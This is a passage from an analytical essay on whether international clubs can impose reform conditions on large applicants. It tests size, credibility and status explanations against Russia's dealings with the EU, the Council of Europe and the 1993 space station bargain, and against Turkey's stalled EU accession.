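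Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, adds that favoured post-communist borrowers had more suspensions overall. In 2000 he had written that the Fund was less likely to suspend such countries after a violation. Both could be true if these countries violated their agreements often enough, but the finding on the length of suspensions is firmer.

Russia was both large and strategically important, so it is hard to say which of these protected it. The African study, which covers 53 countries from 1990 to 2000, helps separate the two. A country's IMF quota, which Stone uses to measure its size, had no detectable effect on how long a suspension lasted, but American aid did. By his best estimate, the average suspension lasted almost 24 months for countries at the bottom of the aid scale and less than six for those at the top, where Egypt was. Members of the CFA franc zone,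 whose currency France guaranteed, regained access almost 17 months sooner than comparable countries outside it. Falling reserves helped explain why the Fund suspended a loan, but not how long it waited before lending again.

A powerful shareholder's interest therefore seems to have protected African borrowers more than their size did. But these borrowers were all small compared with the shareholders, so the study can't rule out that size would matter for a peer.

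Research on foreign aid suggests some caution about Stone's argument. *Can foreign aid donors credibly threaten to suspend aid?* surveys donor officials. It starts from the observation that donors often suspend aid to strategically important countries, and that they respond differently to different offences in the same country. A donor might suspend aid over election fraud, for example, but not over a corruption scandal. Frequent suspensions are compatible with Stone's model, but the variation between offences is harder to fit into it because the model gives each country a single level of importance.

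A loan also differs from membership because the Fund can resume lending one month and stop again a few months later, whereas a club may find it very hard to remove a state it has admitted. Members therefore have more reason to hold out before admitting one. And Stone's evidence concerns only the threat, since the Fund had not promised these borrowers anything comparable to membership.

He proposes making the Fund more independent of its leading shareholders. It could then credibly threaten a long suspension, because it would not bear the diplomatic consequences. The EU has left most such decisions to national governments. This weakens its threat less than one might expect, because a single dissatisfied government can keep a candidate out, but it makes the EU's promise of membership harder to believe.

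### How far the two views differ

Much of the credibility argument could be restated as an argument about size, because an applicant's size can change p and q as well as O and C. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier themselves write that credibility depends largely on bargaining power. Someone who thinks leverage needs a small, dependent applicant could accept their whole model as a description of how size affects leverage.

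Credibility can fail for reasons that have little to do with an applicant's size. Macedonia was small and dependent, but its government had good reason to doubt the promise of membership because of a dispute over the country's name. Serbia and Montenegro were also small, and they moved closer to membership without much reform. Neither the EU's record nor the IMF's settles whether a club could make its promise credible to a peer.

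On this view, a club can gain leverage by agreeing its budget in advance, limiting its own vetoes or letting an independent body judge compliance, but it can't do much about the size of an applicant's home market. A more believable promise helps least when the applicant has good alternatives, because p multiplies M − O. Raising p by 0.1 adds 0.8 to the left side when the outside option is worth 2, and only 0.3 when it is worth 7. A peer power usually has good alternatives, so a firm promise may achieve little unless the club can offer something that the applicant badly wants and can't get elsewhere.

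## The view that great powers join only as equals, and Russia in the 1990s

On the third view, a great power will join a club only as an equal that helps write the rules. It regards taking rules from others as a loss of rank, so it may refuse even a generous and believable offer if other states wrote the terms. On the first two views, by contrast, a big enough reward should bring reform if the state believes the promise. Russia is an obvious case to examine, because its president spoke in the 1990s of joining the EU, it never became a candidate, and its government had given up the idea by the end of the decade.

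### What rank adds to the calculation

The political scientists Larson and Shevchenko (2010), in *Status Seekers*, trace Chinese and Russian foreign policy since the Cold War to a wish to restore great-power status. China's standing had suffered after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and Russia's after the Soviet Union broke up. They draw on social identity theory from psychology, which holds that people take part of their identity from the groups they belong to and want those groups to be distinctive and well regarded. Their later book, *Quest for Status*, describes several ways for a state to seek recognition. It can emulate the leading states, as Catherine the Great did in trying to westernise Russia. It can also compete with them, or be creative and seek distinction in some other area.

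Their advice to American policymakers conflicts with the EU's method, since the Copenhagen criteria require Western democratic reforms. According to *Prestige Matters*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the 2010 article, China and Russia are more likely to help govern the world when they expect to gain prestige from it. The brief adds that real cooperation requires letting both keep their distinctive identities, without making them adopt such reforms.

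The Russian government has used similar language in official documents. In its foreign policy concept, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) called Russia a "unique country-civilization" and based the country's place in the world partly on its permanent seat on the UN Security Council and its position as one of the two largest nuclear powers. The ministry published this a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, so it is poor evidence of what an earlier government would have accepted.

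The loss of rank can go into the earlier condition as a separate cost, S. A government that expects no chance of entry without reform then complies when

p × (M − O) > C + S.

For the applicant that has poor alternatives and trusts the promise, the left side was 7.2 and the adoption cost was 3. If it also loses 5 in rank (S) by taking the club's rules, the right side rises to 8 and it refuses. On a moderate version of the view, a larger reward can still succeed. Raising M from 10 to 12 brings the left side to 9, and the government complies. On the strong version, S is larger than any reward the club could offer.

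Either way, the proposed remedy is to let the applicant help write the terms, which reduces S. But the applicant will presumably remove the conditions it minds most. This reduces C too, but the club gets less reform, and it could admit the great power with very little of the change the conditions were meant to produce.

Concern for rank doesn't always lead a state to refuse a club's rules, since joining a prestigious club can raise its standing. According to social identity theory, a low-ranking group will try to emulate the group above it if that group seems open to newcomers, and will try another strategy if it seems closed. A state that cared strongly about rank might therefore start by copying the West and stop once it concluded that the West would not let it in. An observer could easily mistake that change for a refusal to accept rules at all.

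### What Russia and the EU said about membership

In his first months in charge, Boris Yeltsin told NATO's secretary-general that membership was "a long-term political aim" for Russia, according to PISM's *A Europe “Whole and Free” Is Possible When Russia Returns to Democracy*. Russia and the European Community, soon to become the EU, began with trade. The Los Angeles Times' *EC Opens Route to a Free Trade Pact With Russia* reported that in April 1993 the Community's foreign ministers authorised talks that might lead to free trade with Russia, though officials did not expect it until well into the next century.

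Yeltsin went to Brussels in December 1993, three days before parliamentary elections, and signed a declaration promising closer relations. "We want to be part and parcel of European life," he told reporters. Havemann and Boudreaux (1993) reported in *Yeltsin, EC Officials Sign Trade Declaration* that his deputy prime minister, Alexander Shokhin, expected Russia to become an associate member in 1998. Shokhin also said that Russia could not yet let West European car makers into its market, which suggests he did not think association meant accepting all the Community's rules.

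Russia and the EU signed their Partnership and Cooperation Agreement on Corfu in June 1994. Yeltsin said it would bring Russia back into economic Europe "as an equal partner". At dinner the night before, the French president, François Mitterrand, had said Russian membership could be considered only in "the long term, the very long term", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, EU Sign 'Historic' Pact*.

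The agreement gave Russia trading terms as good as those of the Union's other ordinary partners and set up two summits a year. Its aims included bringing Russia's laws closer to the Union's and holding talks on a free trade area. But Dundovich points out in *The Russia of Yeltsin Looks to Europe* that it contained no suggestion of integration, whereas the Community treated its agreements with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia as the start of gradual integration. This mattered because the 1993 Copenhagen promise of membership covered only the "associated" countries of Central and Eastern Europe, and the Corfu agreement did not make Russia one of them. The Union was asking Russia to bring its laws closer without the promise that made Poland do so.

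Yeltsin kept asking for EU membership. During the first war in Chechnya, which began in December 1994, he said he hoped Finland would "make all efforts for Russia to be accepted into the European Union", as The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Enlists Finns* reported. In Helsinki in 1997, he surprised the press by again proposing that Russia join, according to The Irish Times' *Beyond the G8 Yeltsin sees his country in the EU*. Russia did not formally apply after either remark.

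In June 1999 the European Union (1999) adopted a common strategy on Russia. It committed the Union to bringing Russia into the European and world economy, helping it meet the requirements of the World Trade Organization, and examining how a free trade area might follow. The Russian government replied in October with its own medium-term strategy for 2000 to 2010. The government wanted cooperation in a Europe without dividing lines, and sought neither full nor associate membership. Kempe, in *Vorzeichenwechsel und neue Herausforderungen in der russischen Europapolitik*, a German study of Russia's changing policy towards Europe, describes the absence of any intention to join as the document's basic premise. Kempe writes that no other Soviet successor state had until then set out its position on the Union without linking it to a wish to join. Ukraine had adopted a strategy of integration into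 the EU the year before, and Moldova had adopted one for becoming an associate member.

The government wanted EU money for economic restructuring, help with banking and transport, and support for joining the World Trade Organization, so the strategy was far from hostile to the Union. But Kempe notes that on Chechnya, Putin's administration would cooperate with Europe only on Russian terms.

### Why a state that was never a candidate proves little

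At least three readings fit this history. Russia may have been too large and too heavily armed for outsiders to influence; its nuclear weapons alone would put it among Levitsky and Way's low-leverage states. Or nobody tried membership conditionality on Russia, because the Union never offered it entry. Or Russia would have refused the Union's rules whatever it got in return.

In the notation above, these readings correspond to a high O, a p close to zero and a large S. Any one of them is enough to stop a government from reforming to gain membership. All three therefore predict what happened, so we can't tell from Russia's failure to become a candidate which is right.

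The statements of Russia's leaders are only weak evidence. Yeltsin's repeated requests count against the idea that Russia never wanted to join. But a request committed him to almost nothing, and he never had to say whether he would accept the whole acquis, with foreign inspectors checking how Russian courts applied it. The 1999 strategy is also weak evidence, because a government with no prospect of membership loses nothing by saying it doesn't want to join, and may avoid some embarrassment.

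The causes may also be linked. Russia had nearly 150 million people, far more than any member state. The members may have withheld an offer because of Russia's size, or because they expected it to refuse, and Russia may have lost interest because no offer came. If so, Russia's size, the lack of a promise of membership and the injury to its rank were all part of one sequence, and singling out one as the cause makes limited sense.

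A candidate shows what it is willing to give up when a club makes the next step toward membership depend on something painful, as Croatia did over the arrest of Ante Gotovina. The European Union never tested Russia this way, but two other clubs set conditions for Russia, and it accepted them.

### Joining the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is an organisation for human rights and democracy, separate from the EU. Its best-known body is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Russia applied to join in May 1992. When Yeltsin repeated his wish to join at the organisation's Vienna summit in 1993, The Independent reported that members and officials responded cautiously, saying that democratic elections, reforms and a framework for human rights would have to come first. In February 1995 the Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, suspended work on the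 application because of the war in Chechnya. It resumed in September, after deciding that Russia was now committed to a political solution.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Russia's request for membership of the Council of Europe* (1996) sets out the terms. Russia was to ratify the European Convention on Human Rights within a year of joining. It was to stop executions on the day it joined and ratify Protocol No. 6, which abolishes the death penalty in peacetime, within three years. Other terms covered prisons, the security service, religious property and the withdrawal of Russian troops from Moldova. Russia was also to "denounce as wrong" the idea that its neighbours, the "near abroad", formed a zone of special influence. At least on paper, Russia accepted an unusual amount of outside instruction, including on its rank among its neighbours.

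But most of these commitments were due only after Russia joined, so the members were granting membership first and trusting that reform would follow. The Assembly judged that Russia was willing to meet the organisation's standards and "will be able in the near future" to do so. Human Rights Watch drew attention to the wording, in which the Assembly "noted" that Russia "intended" to adopt the conditions.

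Several of those involved said so openly. One of the three parliamentarians preparing the recommendation told the British House of Commons that Russia had not yet reached the standard, and that inviting it would be a political judgment because it was more likely to improve as a full member than "out in the cold" (Hansard, 1996). A peer later asked the British government to make Russia wait until its legal order fully conformed, and the government said no (Hansard, 1996). Another minister complained about the Assembly's "growing list of conditions" and expected governments to assess compliance in broad political terms (Hansard, 1996).

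Yeltsin understood the members' fear of leaving Russia outside. The day before the vote, he warned that rejection would strengthen the separatists in Chechnya and weaken Russia's democrats. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Criticized but Admitted to Council of Europe* reported that Western governments also lobbied for admission. The Assembly voted 164 to 35 to admit Russia. The members evidently thought that excluding an unreformed Russia would be worse for them than admitting it, so Russia had little need to reform first.

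Russia's size probably helped it enter before it had complied. A commentary in The Moscow Times' *Into the European Fold* argued that nobody had expected "this enormous country" to become a model democracy within a few years, so the test had become its will to reform. But Russia was not the only country to enter before complying, since the Assembly was attaching lists of promises to the entry of other new members too.

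Afterwards, its record on some of the main commitments was as follows:

| Commitment | Due | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|
| Ratify the Convention on Human Rights | February 1997 | Ratified it in May 1998 |
| Stop executions | On entry, February 1996 | Continued for some months, then stopped |
| Ratify Protocol No. 6 on the death penalty | February 1999 | Signed it in April 1997 but never ratified it |
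| Move prisons to the Justice Ministry | As soon as possible | Moved them in 1998 |
| Withdraw the 14th Army from Moldova | October 1997 | Reduced the force but left troops there |
| Settle disputes with neighbours peacefully | At once | Seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded Ukraine in 2022 |

The death penalty shows that partial compliance could still matter. The Russian parliament never ratified the protocol, yet the state stopped executing people in 1996, and in 2009 the Constitutional Court relied partly on Russia's signature when it barred courts from passing death sentences. Ratifying the Convention also let Russians take their government to the court in Strasbourg, and a great many did. Membership changed some things, but Russia kept its commitments about prisons and courts much better than those about troops and neighbours.

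The threat of exclusion had little effect once Russia had joined. After the seizure of Crimea in 2014, the Assembly took away the Russian delegation's voting rights. Russia boycotted the Assembly in response and, from 2017, withheld its payments to the organisation. The Assembly restored the voting rights in 2019. Russia remained a member until after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 it gave notice that it was leaving, and the next day the member governments ended its membership with immediate effect.

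This record doesn't support the strong form of the status view, because Russia campaigned for years to join a body that would judge its courts and prisons. It fits a milder form, in which the government valued the prestige of belonging more than it minded rules that it expected to apply loosely. It provides little evidence about whether Russia would have reformed first to get in, since the members did not insist on that.

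### Giving up a rocket contract for a place on the space station

The space station deal came closer to real conditionality, because Russia had to give something up before it got the main reward. In 1991 the Russian trading company Glavkosmos agreed to sell India's space agency two rocket engines that burn extremely cold fuel, and the technology to make more. The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among supplier states to limit exports of missiles and the means of building them. Russia was not a member and argued that the engines were too specialised to be easily turned into weapons, but the United States imposed trade sanctions on both organisations in 1992.

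Logsdon and Millar (2001) recount the bargain that followed in detail in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*. In March 1993 the heads of the Russian Space Agency and the spacecraft maker Energia wrote to NASA proposing a joint station, which they said could save billions of dollars. At a summit in April, Yeltsin reportedly suggested that Russia might cancel the Indian contract if the United States made up the lost income. The Americans replied that a part in the station and access to the commercial satellite launch market were enough incentive.

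The United States could withhold both satellite launches and cooperation in space. Most commercial satellites were American or had American parts, so launching them from Russian sites required an American export licence. When the Russians had still not agreed by June, the Clinton administration made clear that talks on space cooperation could not advance, and threatened to extend sanctions to more Russian organisations if there was no settlement by 15 July. Russia settled that day, on terms that let it deliver engines to India but not the know-how to build them. One official told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that an engine might sell for only $2 million or $3 million without the technology, so most of the contract's value lay in the technology Russia had agreed to withhold.

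In September the two governments signed the other half of the bargain. Russia promised in writing to follow the missile regime's standards, and gained entry to the commercial launch market and a programme of joint space flight. The United States would pay $400 million for Russian services in the programme's early phases. In December the existing partners invited Russia to become a full partner in the station. Russia also entered the missile regime in steps. According to an official account published by the Federation of American Scientists, it would start as an observer and would have to put export controls in place before it could become a partner. It became a partner in the regime in 1995.

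Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, defended the decision to parliament on financial grounds. He said staying on good terms with the Americans would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from India, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). Cancelling would also remove a possible competitor in the launch business. Koptev was in effect comparing M with O, and by his figures, joining was worth $250 million more.

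The government also faced political opposition at home. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported that some Russians accused it of trading the country's interests for American political support. Parliament claimed the right to decide whether Russia could join the missile regime, but the government went ahead anyway.

### Whether the limits on missile exports held

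Russia mostly kept to the terms on the Indian contract. An Indian minister told parliament in Delhi that Russia would supply seven engines without the technology, although The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* also reported a claim by Indian space scientists that they had already received drawings. The Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation* confirms that India received seven engines and a ground model, and used them as the starting point for its own upper stage. India did eventually build that stage, though more slowly than it would have with the technology.

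The record of other transfers is less clear. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press* lists press reports of some, including Russian help from the mid-1990s with an Indian submarine-launched missile.

In December 2000, Logsdon and Millar asked ten specialists what cooperation on the space station had achieved. Most thought it had improved Russian behaviour. The Russian Space Agency had created an export control department and trained staff across its industry, and hardly any of the main station contractors had faced American sanctions or public accusations of serious violations. Firms with no share in the work had more often looked for buyers in countries that worried Washington. One participant was unimpressed, because the station employed only a small part of the Russian rocket industry and the basic technology of ballistic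 missiles was fifty years old and widely available. Another warned that no space programme would make Russia give up its lucrative relationship with Iran.

Logsdon and Millar conclude that the effect was significant within the space industry and weaker the further one looked beyond it, but they say that nobody had yet seriously tried to measure the effect. The firms that won American contracts may have been better run or easier to supervise from the start, in which case comparing them with other firms exaggerates the contracts' effect. NASA paid for the study but left the editors fully independent. Russia probably honoured the specific bargain, and the firms with most to lose probably became more careful, but there is no good evidence of a wider change in what the Russian state was willing to export.

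The way the Americans presented this deal matters for the status view. Leon Fuerth, one of its main architects, told the same gathering that they had intended a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble". They invited Russia partly to help it preserve human space flight, an emblem of its rank as a great power. Russia also brought years of experience running space stations, and its engineers advised on the new design. The American programme was itself in trouble, having survived a vote in the House of Representatives by 216 to 215 in June 1993. A year later, after Russia had joined, the margin was over a hundred.

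Russia was not always treated as an equal, however. It helped plan the station but had to accept the missile rules, which it had no part in writing. Some Russians complained that the United States dominated the project and would push them aside once it had learned what they knew. The participants disagreed about whether flattering Russia did any good. One argued that equality gave the United States some leverage because Putin's government valued it highly. Another thought that calling Russia a great power while acting as if it were weak only humiliated it further.

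One specialist described prestige as a reason for Russia to comply with export controls, because selling to poorer countries with bad reputations did not show that Russian engineers could compete at the highest level, "which is precisely where they want to be". On this account, adopting the controls was one of the conditions of belonging to the leading group.

### Whether Russia was simply too poor to refuse

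A supporter of the size view could reply that Russia gave way in 1993 because it was desperate, and the evidence for this is strong. State orders for rockets and missiles had collapsed, and the industry was searching for any foreign customer that would keep its workers employed. Yeltsin was fighting parliament for his political survival, and at the April summit the Americans brought a $1.6 billion aid package. Dundovich estimates that Russia received over $20 billion in foreign funds between 1992 and 1999. Russia also depended more on trade with the EU than the EU did on trade with Russia. The EU's twelve members accounted for about 35 per cent of Russia's trade in 1994, according to The Moscow Times' *Savings Vote Set*.

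Russia's weakness explains the space deal well. Yeltsin asked for compensation, Koptev defended the outcome by comparing two sums of money, and a richer Russia could have kept its rocket firms in work without foreign contracts. Presenting the deal as a partnership may have made it easier to accept, but we can't tell how much difference this made because we have no comparable offer without the language of equality.

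Poverty does less to explain Russia's entry to the Council of Europe, which had no large market or loans to offer. Recognition as a European democracy was a much bigger part of the reward. Russia might still have hoped that membership would help it with richer organisations, but any money would have come indirectly.

Russia turned away from the West while it was still poor. This timing is the main difficulty for the view that weakness alone had produced its consent, since Russia should then have been most willing when it was poorest. Its foreign policy became more independent under Yevgeny Primakov, foreign minister from January 1996, who wanted a world with several major powers instead of one led by the United States. The government renounced EU membership in October 1999, only a year after a financial crisis in which it had defaulted on its debts. Russia was still poor enough to want European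 money, but it no longer proposed membership as a way to get closer to the EU.

Dundovich attributes the turn mainly to NATO's decision to expand eastwards. She reports that Russians felt they faced the alliance as "19+1", nineteen members with a settled position and one outsider, when they had wanted to be one of twenty equals. NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, over Russian objections, seemed to confirm this. The "19+1" complaint was about rank, and it supports the status view better than anything in Russia's dealings with the EU. But a country may also object to an alliance expanding towards it because it fears for its security, and either motive would have produced much the same protests.

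These arguments are also hard to apply to other powers. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline (2020)* objects that existing theories of status can't explain why Russia has pursued it more aggressively than China. It proposes that a state's willingness to take risks for status depends on whether its power is rising or declining. Russia in the 1990s was declining steeply. It had reason to resent conditions because it was a great power, with as many nuclear weapons as the United States, but it also had reason to accept them because it was poor, with an economy far smaller than the EU's. A rising state with a large economy would need the money less and could more easily wait for terms it had helped to write.

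## Turkey: size or a weak promise

In December 1999, EU leaders meeting in Helsinki declared Turkey a candidate for membership, an offer Russia never had. Over the next five years, the Turkish parliament abolished the death penalty, cut back the army's formal powers and allowed broadcasts in Kurdish. On the simplest version of the size view, Turkey's government should have conceded little, because the country had over 60 million people, more than any member state except Germany, and an economy well above the threshold at which Levitsky and Way class a country as hard to influence.

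Turkey had waited a long time for candidate status. Evin (2005) recounts in *The Future of Turkey in Europe* that it had been an associate member since 1964 and applied for full membership in 1987, but two years later the Commission indefinitely postponed assessing the application. In 1997, a year after concluding a customs union with Turkey, the EU refused to make it a candidate. These refusals allow a comparison of the same large country with and without a believable promise.

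### The reforms of 2001 to 2004

Most of the changes came in a few large packages:

| Date | What the Turkish parliament or state did |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | Amended more than 30 articles of the constitution, limited the death penalty to wartime and terrorism, and gave civilians a majority on the National Security Council |
| August 2002 | Abolished the death penalty in peacetime, and allowed broadcasts and private lessons in Kurdish |
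| July 2003 | Took away the executive powers of the Security Council's secretariat and let a civilian run it |
| May 2004 | Removed the death penalty from the constitution and abolished the State Security Courts, which tried political offences |
| June 2004 | Began broadcasting in Kurdish on the state channel |

Some of this was politically difficult. Generals had used the National Security Council to instruct elected governments, and in 1997 they used it to push one out of office. In 1999 a Turkish court had sentenced Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdish armed group PKK, to death. The Nationalist Action Party, one of the three parties in government, voted against abolishing the death penalty, and the measure passed with opposition votes.

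Other changes were smaller than they looked. Turkey had executed nobody since 1984, so abolishing the death penalty changed the law more than practice. The first Kurdish programmes ran for only about half an hour a week.

### How much credit the EU deserves

*Costs, Commitment and Compliance* (Schimmelfennig, Engert and Knobel, 2003) compares Turkey with two other hard cases, Latvia and Slovakia under its prime minister Vladimír Mečiar. It concludes that the EU works by "reinforcement by reward", a material bargain with governments, and that its success depends on how much complying hurts those governments at home.

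Among the three countries, the smaller ones did not consistently change more. Slovakia had about five million people, yet Mečiar kept mistreating his opponents until he lost power in 1998, even though this had kept his country out of the first group to start accession talks. Latvia, which was smaller, eased its citizenship rules for Russian speakers. Turkey had more than ten times Slovakia's population and changed a good deal more than Slovakia did under Mečiar.

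Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier attribute Turkey's early reforms to its candidate status, which made membership more believable, and to the 2002 election, which brought the Justice and Development Party (AKP) to power. The AKP, which had religious roots, had its own reasons to restrain the secular state establishment and might have wanted some of these reforms anyway, so the EU's share of the credit is hard to determine.

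In a working paper on the AKP, the political scientist Saatcioglu goes further and argues that the party did not pursue democratic reform out of liberal conviction or because it found the promise of membership credible. One of its motives was electoral, since most Turkish voters wanted to join the EU and the party's religious supporters hoped that EU conditions would bring them more religious freedom.

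Her account can't explain the whole period, because the 2001 amendments and the peacetime abolition of the death penalty came before the AKP took office. Even if the AKP's motive was electoral, the EU deserves some credit, because a party that reforms to please voters who want membership is responding indirectly to the offer. Such a party may lose interest when the voters do, and Turkish support for joining did later fall considerably.

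Turkey could also win a nearer reward than membership, the start of accession talks. In December 2002 EU leaders promised to open talks without delay if Turkey met the political criteria by December 2004. A government that doubted it would ever join could still work hard for that decision, which was only two years away and depended on fairly clear conditions. On 17 December 2004 the leaders agreed to begin negotiations in October 2005.

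This complicates the view that Turkey reformed because the EU's promise of membership was credible and stopped because the promise was broken. Opening the talks was the most attractive reward the EU could offer in the short term, and the next big one was many years away. Reform might therefore have slowed even if the members had remained enthusiastic, but their enthusiasm was already fading. Barysch, Grabbe and colleagues describe the mood in Turkey as sombre before the talks opened.

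### Votes, money and a French referendum

Much of the members' reluctance concerned what Turkey would be like as a member, however well it reformed. Its voting weight is the easiest part to calculate. Eurostat counted about 450 million people in the EU at the start of 2025, including 83.6 million in Germany. Turkey had about 85.7 million, so it would be the largest member of an enlarged Union of 536 million, with 16.0 per cent of the population compared with Germany's 15.6 per cent.

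As an EU member, Turkey would count the same as Malta in Council votes towards the required 55 per cent of states (16 out of 28), but more than any other member towards the required 65 per cent of the population.

A group of at least four states can block a law if together they have over 35 per cent of the Union's population. In the enlarged Union, that would be about 188 million people. Turkey and Germany would have 169 million between them, so the Netherlands and Austria could easily supply the rest. Without Germany, Turkey would need partners with another 102 million people, such as Spain, Poland and Romania. Turkey could not pass or block a law alone, but it would be a valuable partner in almost any blocking group.

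A state's share of voting power can differ from its share of the population. *The Impact of Turkey's Membership on EU Voting* (Baldwin and Widgrén 2005) measures power with the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a state could turn a winning group into a losing one by leaving it. Suppose three states have 50, 30 and 20 votes, and a proposal needs 60. The first state can win with either or both of the others, and all three of these groups lose if it leaves. The second and third states are each essential only when paired with the first alone. That makes five cases in which a state is essential, and the first state accounts for three of them. It therefore has 60 per cent of the power, and the others have 20 per cent each, even though the second has more votes than the third.

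Baldwin and Widgrén applied the index to a Union of 29 members, the 25 of the time plus Bulgaria, Romania, Croatia and Turkey. They used the 55 and 65 per cent thresholds from a constitutional treaty. That treaty later failed, but its replacement kept the thresholds. The table sets their results beside present-day population shares. The two columns cover slightly different memberships because Baldwin and Widgrén's Union included Britain.

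| State | Share of population with Turkey inside, 2025 figures | Share of voting power, 2005 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Germany | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| France | 12.8% | 7.6% |
| Poland | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Malta | 0.1% | 1.4% |

Turkey would clearly have been more powerful in the Council than France, Italy or Britain, and Baldwin and Widgrén thought this might make its membership less acceptable. But its entry would hardly have stopped the Council from making decisions. They estimated that a randomly chosen proposal had a 12.9 per cent chance of passing with 27 members, and a 12.2 per cent chance after Turkey and Croatia had joined.

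How much voting power existing members would lose depends on the measure. On the Banzhaf index, enlargement from 25 to 29 members reduced Germany's share only from 10.4 to 10.2 per cent and left France's almost unchanged. On the Shapley–Shubik index, which considers the order in which states might come to support a proposal, Germany's share fell from 15.8 to 13.6 per cent and France's from 10.3 to 9.3. These losses resulted from the entry of all four new members, not Turkey alone. The calculations also treat every coalition, or every order, as equally likely, although real governments ally with some states more often than others. The results give much stronger support to the worry that Turkey would become a leading member than to the worry that the EU could no longer take decisions.

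Turkey would also have been expensive. Payments to the eastern countries that joined the EU in 2004 were capped at 4 per cent of their output. Turkey's output that year was about $400 billion, so the same cap would have allowed it about $16 billion a year, or roughly an eighth of the EU's budget at the time. This is a rough upper limit, and Turkey would have paid something back in contributions. The potential cost helps explain why EU leaders would not let the talks finish before they had settled the budget from 2014.

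The negotiating framework of 2005 weakened the promise further. Turkey had to adopt the EU's rules in full, but the framework called the talks "open-ended" and, as Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier note, allowed for permanent exceptions to the normal rights of membership. It mentioned exceptions for the movement of people, regional funds and agriculture, where a populous, poor country would have the largest effect.

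France added another obstacle in March 2005, seven months before the talks began, by writing its referendum requirement into the constitution. Austria also announced a referendum on Turkey. In 2008 the lower house of the French parliament voted to confine the requirement to countries whose population exceeded 5 per cent of the EU's, which would have covered Turkey and Ukraine but none of the Balkan candidates. The Senate rejected this explicit size test, and the final version let parliament waive the referendum by a three-fifths majority.

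A member state's referendum on accession weakens the candidate's incentive to reform because the candidate can do little about the result. If each of 27 members is 97 per cent likely to ratify an accession treaty, independently of the others, the chance that all of them ratify is 44 per cent. If one of them instead holds a referendum with even odds, that chance falls to 23 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, but a single uncertain vote can still roughly halve the chance that complying will lead to membership.

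### Cyprus, religion and Turkish politics

Several other causes would have hurt a much smaller candidate too. Cyprus joined the EU in May 2004 while still divided, a week after Greek Cypriots had rejected a United Nations plan to reunite the island and Turkish Cypriots had accepted it. Membership gave Cyprus a veto over Turkey's talks. In 2005 Turkey signed the Additional Protocol, which extended its customs union to the new members, but it refused to open its ports and airports to traffic from Cyprus. The members responded in December 2006 by freezing eight negotiating chapters and agreeing to close no others until Turkey complied. Cyprus and France later blocked more on their own. By 2017 around half of the chapters were frozen.

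Cyprus, with under a million people, held up Turkey's candidacy, and Greece did much the same to Macedonia, so a dispute of this kind can stop a candidate of any size. The candidate's response may depend more on size. Macedonia eventually changed its name to satisfy Greece, but Turkey has never opened its ports to Cyprus. Politis' *Ράπισμα της Κομισιόν στην Τουρκία* (2026), a Cypriot newspaper report, confirms that the Commission still lists the protocol among Turkey's unmet obligations. The contrast with Macedonia is some of the better evidence that Turkey's outside option mattered, but it isn't conclusive, because opening the ports could also have looked like recognising the Cypriot government, which would have damaged any Turkish leader politically.

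The effects of religion and public opinion are harder to separate from those of size. Between 2005 and 2010, 55 to 59 per cent of people polled across the EU opposed Turkish membership. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that a majority opposed it even if Turkey met the conditions, and that Europeans trusted Turks much less than they trusted people from other candidate countries. Turkish reforms could do little to reduce this opposition.

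Still, religion alone doesn't explain how governments behaved. Albania and Kosovo have Muslim majorities, but Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier find no principled or cultural opposition to the Western Balkan countries among mainstream governments and parties. People may have objected to Turkey as a Muslim country chiefly because it would be among the largest members. We can't tell from the polls how many would have accepted a Turkey of five million people.

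After 2005, many Turks concluded that the EU was applying double standards, and the cross-party agreement behind the reforms broke down. The government looked elsewhere for partners and adopted EU rules only when they suited it. By 2010 it was undoing some of the earlier reforms. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier regard Turkey as the clearest case of a weaker membership promise reducing the EU's influence on a country's politics.

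Their sequence of events is plausible. France changed its constitution and the EU wrote its open-ended framework while Turkey was still reforming, well before the more serious reversals. But the AKP's interests had changed too. In its first years it needed protection from the army and hostile courts, and EU reforms offered some. As it gained control of the state, further reform would have reduced its power. Reform therefore became less attractive to the AKP just as the promise of membership was weakening, and either change could have ended the reforms.

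### Why Poland got in

Poland is the obvious comparison because it was also large and poor when it applied, and had many farmers. In 2004 it had 38 million people and an output of $256 billion. Turkey had nearly 70 million people and an output of about $400 billion, so incomes per head were similar. Under the 4 per cent ceiling, Poland could have received about $10 billion a year and Turkey about $16 billion. In Baldwin and Widgrén's calculation, Turkey had nearly twice Poland's voting power.

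By these measures, Turkey would have been somewhat less than twice as hard to absorb as Poland. That difference seems too small to explain why Poland joined about six years after starting talks while Turkey remained outside. The members could admit a large, poor country when they wanted to, and they handled the expense with caps, transition periods and lower farm payments.

Poland's size may even have made its entry more likely. It had about half the combined population of the ten countries that joined in 2004, and German governments in particular did not want an eastern enlargement without it. Leaving it out would have defeated much of the purpose. Poland's large population made admission more expensive for the members, but it also meant they had more to lose by excluding it.

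A defender of the size view could answer that the effect of size isn't proportional. Poland was never going to outrank France or Germany, whereas Turkey would have matched Germany and outranked France. Governments might accept a new middle-sized member fairly calmly but refuse one that would displace them at the top, even if the costs on paper were only twice as high. This argument is plausible but almost impossible to test with only one applicant of each kind, and the two countries also differed in religion, relations with existing members and how long they had been democracies.

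The Western Balkan countries, by contrast, are small enough for the EU's institutions and budget to absorb easily, as Vachudova explains in *EU Leverage and National Interests in the Balkans*. The members therefore had little to lose by continuing the process and could expect a more stable region in return. Small size made a promise easier to keep, but the Macedonian case has already shown that it didn't guarantee the members would keep it.

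### Talks without a destination

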